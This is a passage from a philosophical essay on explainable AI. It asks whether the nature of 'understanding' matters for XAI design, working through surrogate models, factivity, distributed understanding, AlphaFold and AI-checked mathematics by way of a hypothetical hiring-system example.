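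The concepts lead to different verdicts on April's message, so a theory would help more there. Even then, the company could answer most of the practical questions without the word "understanding" by reporting that the message shows April one way to improve her rank but not whether the rejection was fair.

### Keeping several concepts

A pluralist would keep all of these concepts and use each where it works best. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on open problems in the field, gives this position some support by pointing out that different XAI methods may provide different types of understanding. An explanation of one output may help people understand why the system produced it, while a surrogate model may help them understand the whole system. The manifesto also describes functional understanding, which depends only on knowing which inputs go with which outputs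 and might be enough for most users in many cases. If this is right, April's message and Páez's decision trees don't have to compete, because they serve different purposes.

If researchers use different concepts of understanding, they may be unable to compare results. Suppose they test April's web page against a decision tree. With the page, 70% of applicants improve their own applications, and 40% can say how the system would treat somebody else. With the tree, the figures are 50% and 65%. Each product's developer can truthfully say that hers produces more understanding, using the concept she prefers.

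Averaging doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on how the tasks are weighted. The tree wins by 57.5 to 55 if both tasks count equally, but the page wins by 60 to 55 if improving one's own application counts double. We can't work out the right weights from the scores, and a company with a product to sell can choose whichever concept makes it look better.

Leue and colleagues want unified definitions partly so that auditors can certify explainable systems. In their final definition, information counts as an explanation only if it is provably correct and contributes measurably to someone's understanding. Measuring that contribution requires an agreed measure of understanding. But they count a person as understanding if she has just one relevant ability, so the page and the tree could both meet the second condition, and an auditor would have no basis for preferring either.

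Researchers can compare their results without agreeing on a full concept of understanding by reporting what participants had to do, whether the explanation was on the screen at the time, and how many answers were right. Booshehri and colleagues hope that a shared vocabulary will let researchers combine such data. Their own classification may make this harder, since a researcher who thinks of understanding as an ability would have to translate her findings into claims about a process. It would be safer to agree on names for the tasks and displays and let people disagree about what understanding is.

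Fallibilism is another reason to publish the detailed results. If researchers later revise their concept of understanding, they can rescore the old answers by the new standard, which they couldn't do if the only published result were that understanding improved by a fifth.

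## Where the nature of understanding may change what XAI should do

Researchers who publish detailed results can revise their concept of understanding later. But if claim (c) is true, philosophers will never give them a practical reason to do so, because nothing in the metaphysics of understanding could change what XAI should do. A single counterexample would refute (c), and at least four disputes might provide one. In each dispute, a defender of (c) can reply that researchers only have to describe the purpose of the explanation in more detail. This reply works if researchers can do that without first taking sides in the dispute.

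### Explaining a model with a partly false one

Many XAI methods explain a complicated model with a simpler one that only approximates it. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, discusses what he calls the rationalisation objection to these methods. The simpler model uses a completely different procedure from the original and sometimes gives different answers. Critics conclude that the explanation is only a plausible story about the original, like a respectable reason someone invents for something they did on impulse.

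Schuster and Boge (2025) hold that a trustworthy explanation must reflect the processes that a system's predictions depend on. Sullivan (2024) writes in *SIDEs* that Cynthia Rudin rejects opaque models for high-stakes decisions partly because explanations of them "must be wrong".

Whether understanding is factive seems to determine how damaging this is and which software the company should buy. If April can understand why she came tenth only if she grasps a true account of how the system ranked her, the company can't give her that understanding with LIME or a surrogate decision tree. It would have to look inside the system or replace it with one that people can follow. If a useful approximation is enough, the company can keep the system it has.

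Páez argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that XAI should relax the requirement of truth. An underground map distorts distances and the position of the tunnels, which makes the network easier for passengers to understand, provided that the map has the right lines, stations and connections. In an example of Duncan Pritchard's, a man who blames vandals for a fire that faulty wiring caused doesn't understand why his house burned down, which suggests that understanding why something happened requires truth. Páez replies that an engineer can use Newtonian physics to understand why a bridge collapsed, although Newton's theory is strictly speaking false.

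These two examples are compatible, because Newton's theory is wrong about things that make no difference to a bridge, whereas the vandals are the man's entire explanation of the fire. Together they support a moderate view, which Páez mentions, that only the central claims have to be true. A surrogate that simplifies how the system weighs experience may be like the engineer's physics, but one that attributes April's rank to her experience when the system marked her down for being a woman is like the story about the vandals.

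Páez also argues that nobody could meet the factivity condition for an opaque model, whose internal state may consist of millions of interdependent values. That may be true, but it doesn't show that people can understand the model's decisions without meeting the condition, because perhaps nobody understands them.

Fleisher answers the rationalisation objection by comparing explanation models with idealised models in science, which are deliberately inaccurate but still help people understand what they represent. On his view, an explanation model doesn't have to agree perfectly with the original model or work in a similar way. The comparison is good, except that scientists usually know what their models leave out, and rejected applicants don't. Páez therefore requires surrogates to be as faithful as possible and "absolutely transparent about their limitations". Sullivan similarly tries to separate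 successful idealisations from deceptive explanations by looking at how people handle a model's limitations and where it is appropriate to use it, as well as how closely it fits.

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, calls this kind of standard "bounded factivity", meaning truth within explicitly acknowledged limits. He excludes methods that are no better than chance at picking out important features, and he cites a study by Bilodeau and colleagues which found that this is true of many popular methods.

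To see why the limits matter, suppose a surrogate gives the same answer as the hiring system for 950 of 1,000 applicants. Eighty of the applicants have taken a career break, and they account for 40 of the 50 disagreements. The surrogate agrees with the system about 99% of the time for everyone else, but only half the time for people with a career break, which is no better than tossing a coin if the only outputs are "invite" and "reject". The surrogate is true enough for a manager who wants to know roughly how many interviews to schedule. If April has taken a career break, it is useless to her, and she couldn't tell that from the overall figure of 95%.

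Oh also argues that we already accept imperfect explanations from human experts. Studies have found that what experts attend to often doesn't match the reasons they report, yet we trust their judgment because it has proved reliable. But a reliable record is a reason to trust experts' decisions, not their explanations. If a manager with an excellent record tells April that she lacked experience, when the real reason was her gender, the record doesn't make the explanation any more accurate.

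Søndergaard (2023), in *Understanding as Usability and Context-Sensitivity to Interests*, starts from Wilkenfeld's two standards, accuracy and ability, and drops accuracy. He keeps only usability, a person's ability to use a representation of the world to satisfy the interests that matter in the context. His main argument is that one standard is simpler than two, provided usability can explain why accuracy seemed valuable.

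He discusses Grimm's case of a woman who finds her refrigerator warm, sees that somebody has unplugged it, and thinks she understands why it stopped working. But it may have short-circuited first, and somebody may then have unplugged it for fear of fire. If so, a factivist would say that she doesn't understand, because her explanation is false. But her explanation is also bad to act on, since she will probably plug the refrigerator back in.

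The two views can still give different verdicts, because usability for Søndergaard depends on the interests of the person who judges whether somebody understands. You might say at home that a repair technician understands computers better than a software developer, but say the opposite at work when you need an app. Suppose April correctly learns from the surrogate that applicants with more experience rank higher, but not that the system infers her gender from gaps in her employment. If the company only cares whether she can improve her next application, it can truthfully say that she understands her rejection, while April, who wants to know about discrimination, can truthfully deny it. A factivist who thinks that gender was central to the decision would say that the company is wrong, whatever its interests.

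The company can avoid this dispute by specifying whose interests count. If April's interests count, a factivist and Søndergaard would both want an explanation that is accurate about anything in the ranking she might object to, that researchers have checked on applicants like her, and that comes with a warning about where it fails.

A true explanation might still have an advantage on questions nobody has thought of yet. Páez warns that people who know only which inputs go with which outputs can't tell whether a model has found a lasting pattern or one that held only in past data. But Søndergaard counts reliability and scope towards usability, so he can also prefer the explanation that keeps working.

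In *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues use Bas van Fraassen's ideas to build a scientific "theory" of a black-box model. Van Fraassen held that we can accept a theory because it is right about everything observable, without believing what it says about what can't be observed. Such a theory could be all that April needs. A developer who wants to repair the system's inner workings would need to know what they are, but his goal requires this whether or not understanding is factive. So the debate about whether understanding requires truth probably doesn't matter much to XAI, even though truth itself matters a great deal.

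### The driver and the safety system

In *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence*, Zhang, Aronowitz and Aspuru-Guzik (2024) imagine a driver called Bob who is not good at explaining or identifying safe driving. He follows the prompts of his car's safety system and has an excellent driving record. The system can't drive without him. Does Bob understand safe driving?

If understanding has to be in Bob's head, he understands very little about safe driving and needs lessons. If it can belong to Bob and the safety system together, the pair already understands safe driving, and the money is better spent on keeping the system reliable. Researchers face the same choice with the hiring manager and her explanation program. If understanding has to be in her head, they should design explanations that she can eventually do without, and test her with the program closed. If it can belong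 to her and the program together, they should improve the program and test her while she uses it.

Zhang and colleagues avoid choosing by placing very few restrictions on what can count as a subject. In another of their examples, Alice understands physics using a mnemonic she has memorised, and David using one in his notebook. Depending on the context, we may ask about David with his notebook, David without it, or even Alice without her memory.

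They then describe understanding by what the subject does. A "verifier", who may be a teacher, a regulator or anyone else who judges understanding, decides which inputs are relevant to a topic. In the verifier's view, a subject's understanding of the topic is fully characterised by a set of pairs:

(inputs, what the subject produces from them).

For the hiring system, an input might be the question of whether April would have ranked higher with four years' experience. The manager has one set of question-answer pairs with the program and another without it, and we can compare the two question by question. The definition includes no pass mark, so we can't use it alone to judge whether the manager understands the system. Someone still has to decide which set matters and how good the answers must be.

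The company can decide this by stating what help the manager is allowed. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) recommend in *Understanding-First AI Engineering* that any requirement for human understanding specify the "permitted support", along with who should understand what, how deeply and why. In one of their examples, an operator interpreting an unfamiliar condition may consult approved records but has to identify the relevant limit and justify passing the problem on. Two examiners could set the same exam even if one regarded the records as an extension of the operator's mind and the other regarded them only as an aid.

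When the company decides what to permit, it should think mainly about how the program might fail. Suppose the manager catches 90 of every 100 unreasonable rankings with the program and 30 without it. If the program is unavailable for one ranking in fifty, chosen at random, she will still catch almost 89 on average, so she has little need to be good at the job without it. But the program may have learned from the same flawed data as the hiring system, and it would then be likely to fail on the rankings she is supposed to catch. She would need some ability to spot those herself, whichever theory of who understands is right.

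Zhang and colleagues also describe learning in a useful way. They call anything that improves a subject's output a catalyst, whether it is inside or outside the subject, and suggest that learning is the ability to turn inputs into catalysts of one's own. If the company wants its managers to depend less on the program, it can check whether the answers they give without it improve over several months.

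A philosopher might object that this framework leaves the difficult part to the verifier. Zhang and colleagues admit that a verifier can be mistaken. For example, someone who can't tell English from French might watch a language model handle French and conclude that it understands English. Zhang and colleagues suggest that readers who want an objective theory treat the verifier as a placeholder for one. For the hiring system, though, the verifier mostly needs to know about hiring, for example that gaps in employment can reveal an applicant's gender. She wouldn't learn that from any theory of understanding. So claim (c) holds in this case too, at least while the company wants the manager to understand the system for a practical purpose.

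### Understanding proteins with the help of AI

Biologists who use AI generally care more about understanding proteins than about understanding the AI. Stuart holds that a person has pragmatic understanding of a system if she has the skills to manipulate it robustly and successfully for her own goals, and deserves credit for acquiring them. He adds the credit condition because some abilities aren't achievements. A doctor who has learned to spot tumours in X-rays understands more as a result, but someone who sees more detail only because she has perfect eyesight does not.

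Stuart doesn't think current AI systems can earn this sort of credit. But a laboratory's staff can take responsibility for what their instruments produce, and the group can then combine an AI system's abilities with its members' skills. He concludes that any laboratory that uses AlphaFold has some pragmatic understanding of protein folding.

Boge and Mosig set a more demanding standard. They think AlphaFold2 has improved scientists' understanding of the shapes of proteins but not of how proteins fold, because it provides no mechanism. In their view, XAI can help if researchers embed its outputs suitably in scientific research. The outputs usually aren't explanations in themselves, so scientists have to interpret them using background knowledge, and the resulting explanations should be testable like any others in science.

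Suppose an XAI method highlights two amino acids, far apart in the protein's chain, as decisive for the shape that a model predicts. Stuart suggests that we can judge AI tools by their fitness for a purpose, like hammers, which don't have to represent anything. If the laboratory followed Stuart, it would check whether the highlighting helps it choose promising proteins to study. If it followed Boge and Mosig instead, it would turn the highlighting into a hypothesis, perhaps that the two amino acids attract each other and hold the folded chain together. It would then replace one of them and see whether the protein still folds. The highlighting could be a good guide to promising proteins even if this hypothesis is false.

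Oh describes a similar exchange between models and experiments. Researchers form hypotheses from patterns in a model's behaviour, test them against the world, and use what they learn to choose better methods for interpreting the model. He calls the result "mediated understanding" because scientists reach it without direct access to how the model works.

The laboratory can choose between these approaches based on its goal. To develop a drug, it may only need a protein's shape, but a laboratory that studies how proteins fold needs the mechanism. Stuart wouldn't object, since he treats pragmatic understanding as one kind among several. He also argues that scientists often need pragmatic understanding to understand explanations, because grasping an explanation is a skill.

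His condition about credit makes even less difference to XAI. Two biologists might have identical skills, one from years of practice and the other from a brain implant. Only the first deserves credit, so on Stuart's account only she has pragmatic understanding. But both need the same explanations and would pass the same tests.

The consequences are harder to judge if the tools become extremely good. Suppose biologists could predict the effect of any change to a protein and design any protein they liked, although nobody knew the mechanism of folding. Unlike the navy with its lemons, they would never meet a failure they couldn't explain. Boge and Mosig say explanations are valuable at least partly because they equip us to act, but these biologists could already do everything they wanted. A biologist who still felt that something was missing would want to understand folding for its own sake.

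### When nobody needs to check the AI

Mathematicians may face this situation sooner than biologists. Zhu and colleagues report that OpenAI released a collection of AI-written mathematical manuscripts with supporting proof files on 6 October 2026, and that the Association for Human Mathematics responded by calling for a return to a vision of science that "centers human understanding". They consider a task that AI can both carry out and check more reliably without human help. If people are no longer needed to catch mistakes, why should they understand the results?

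Zhu and colleagues give four reasons to value understanding. It can help people work out what they want, as when someone considers what different careers would involve and changes her mind about which to pursue. It can help them achieve goals they already have. People also need it to govern themselves, since the representatives of a community should know who bears the risks of a public investment even if the forecasts are perfect. Finally, some people are curious and want to understand a proof for its own sake.

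A company that explains its AI system only so that people can check it has no reason to keep paying for explanations once the checking is automatic. Zhu and colleagues would instead give human learning its own schedule and budget. For example, an engineer might reconstruct a software fault that an AI system had already repaired, just to understand what went wrong. Zhu and colleagues illustrate their proposals with two hypothetical cases and don't claim to have shown that the proposals work.

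A concept defined by its role can easily accommodate the first three reasons, because researchers can add the new goals to their list of desiderata and ask which abilities serve them. Curiosity is harder to accommodate. XAI researchers expect understanding to connect explanations with something else that people want, but someone who is merely curious about a proof wants only to understand it. In that case, saying that XAI needs whatever fills the role well just means that it needs whatever counts as understanding, which doesn't help anyone design an explanation.

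If the goal is simply "to understand", we also have to decide whether a satisfying but false account would be good enough, and whether a program may do some of the reasoning. We could set these questions aside earlier by asking what April wanted to find out, or what the manager had to do. Zhu and colleagues have to answer both. They define understanding as a sufficiently accurate and connected grasp of a subject, and say it belongs to the person who has it, so an AI system's explanation doesn't by itself create understanding in anyone. Søndergaard would reject accuracy as a separate condition.

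Like Speith and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues rely on what researchers can observe, and they say that their definition "motivates observable, purpose-specific indicators of grasp". But Zhu and colleagues treat these indicators as evidence of understanding, not as what understanding consists in. When the purpose is curiosity, they allow people to explore freely without formal assessment. That is sensible, because nobody needs to test a person who is learning for pleasure, though the designer still has to choose which explanation to show her.

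A simple piece of mathematics illustrates the choice. The first n odd numbers add up to n², so 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. You can prove this with algebra. The rule holds for the first odd number, since 1 = 1². If it holds for the first n odd numbers, adding the next one, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1, which equals (n + 1)², so it also holds for the first n + 1. You can also show it with dots. Placing three dots around two sides of a single dot makes a square of four, placing five more around two sides of that square makes a square of nine, and so on. Many people would say that the algebra convinces them that the rule is true, while the dots show them why.

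Someone who thinks understanding is a set of abilities can agree that the dots are better if people can do more after seeing them, such as finding a similar rule for triangles. If careful tests found no difference, she would have no reason to prefer the dots. Someone who thinks understanding is an inner grasp might still believe that the dots provide more of it, and would recommend them to a person who just wanted to understand. So the two theories could require different explanations, and that person would have no further purpose that could decide between them.

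Letting the learner choose doesn't settle the matter if she wants to understand the rule and not merely to feel that she does. She might prefer the dots only because they feel illuminating, and people often feel that they understand things when they don't.

A defender of claim (c) could reply that any real difference in grasp will show up in some ability if researchers test enough of them. This may well be true of humans, but it is a substantial claim about how inner states relate to abilities, and anyone who relies on it no longer leaves the nature of understanding open. Also, according to claim (c), nothing in the metaphysics of understanding *could* change what XAI should do, but the example of the dots seems to show that something could.

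This argument depends on more than understanding being valuable for its own sake. People who agree that it is could still disagree about whether the valuable thing is an ability or an inner grasp, and that disagreement could affect which explanation a designer should choose. The argument also doesn't apply to April, who doesn't want to understand the company's software for its own sake. At present it mostly applies to people who use AI to pursue mathematics or science out of curiosity. Zhu and colleagues think there could be many more such people if AI eventually does most of the work that people now do for a living.
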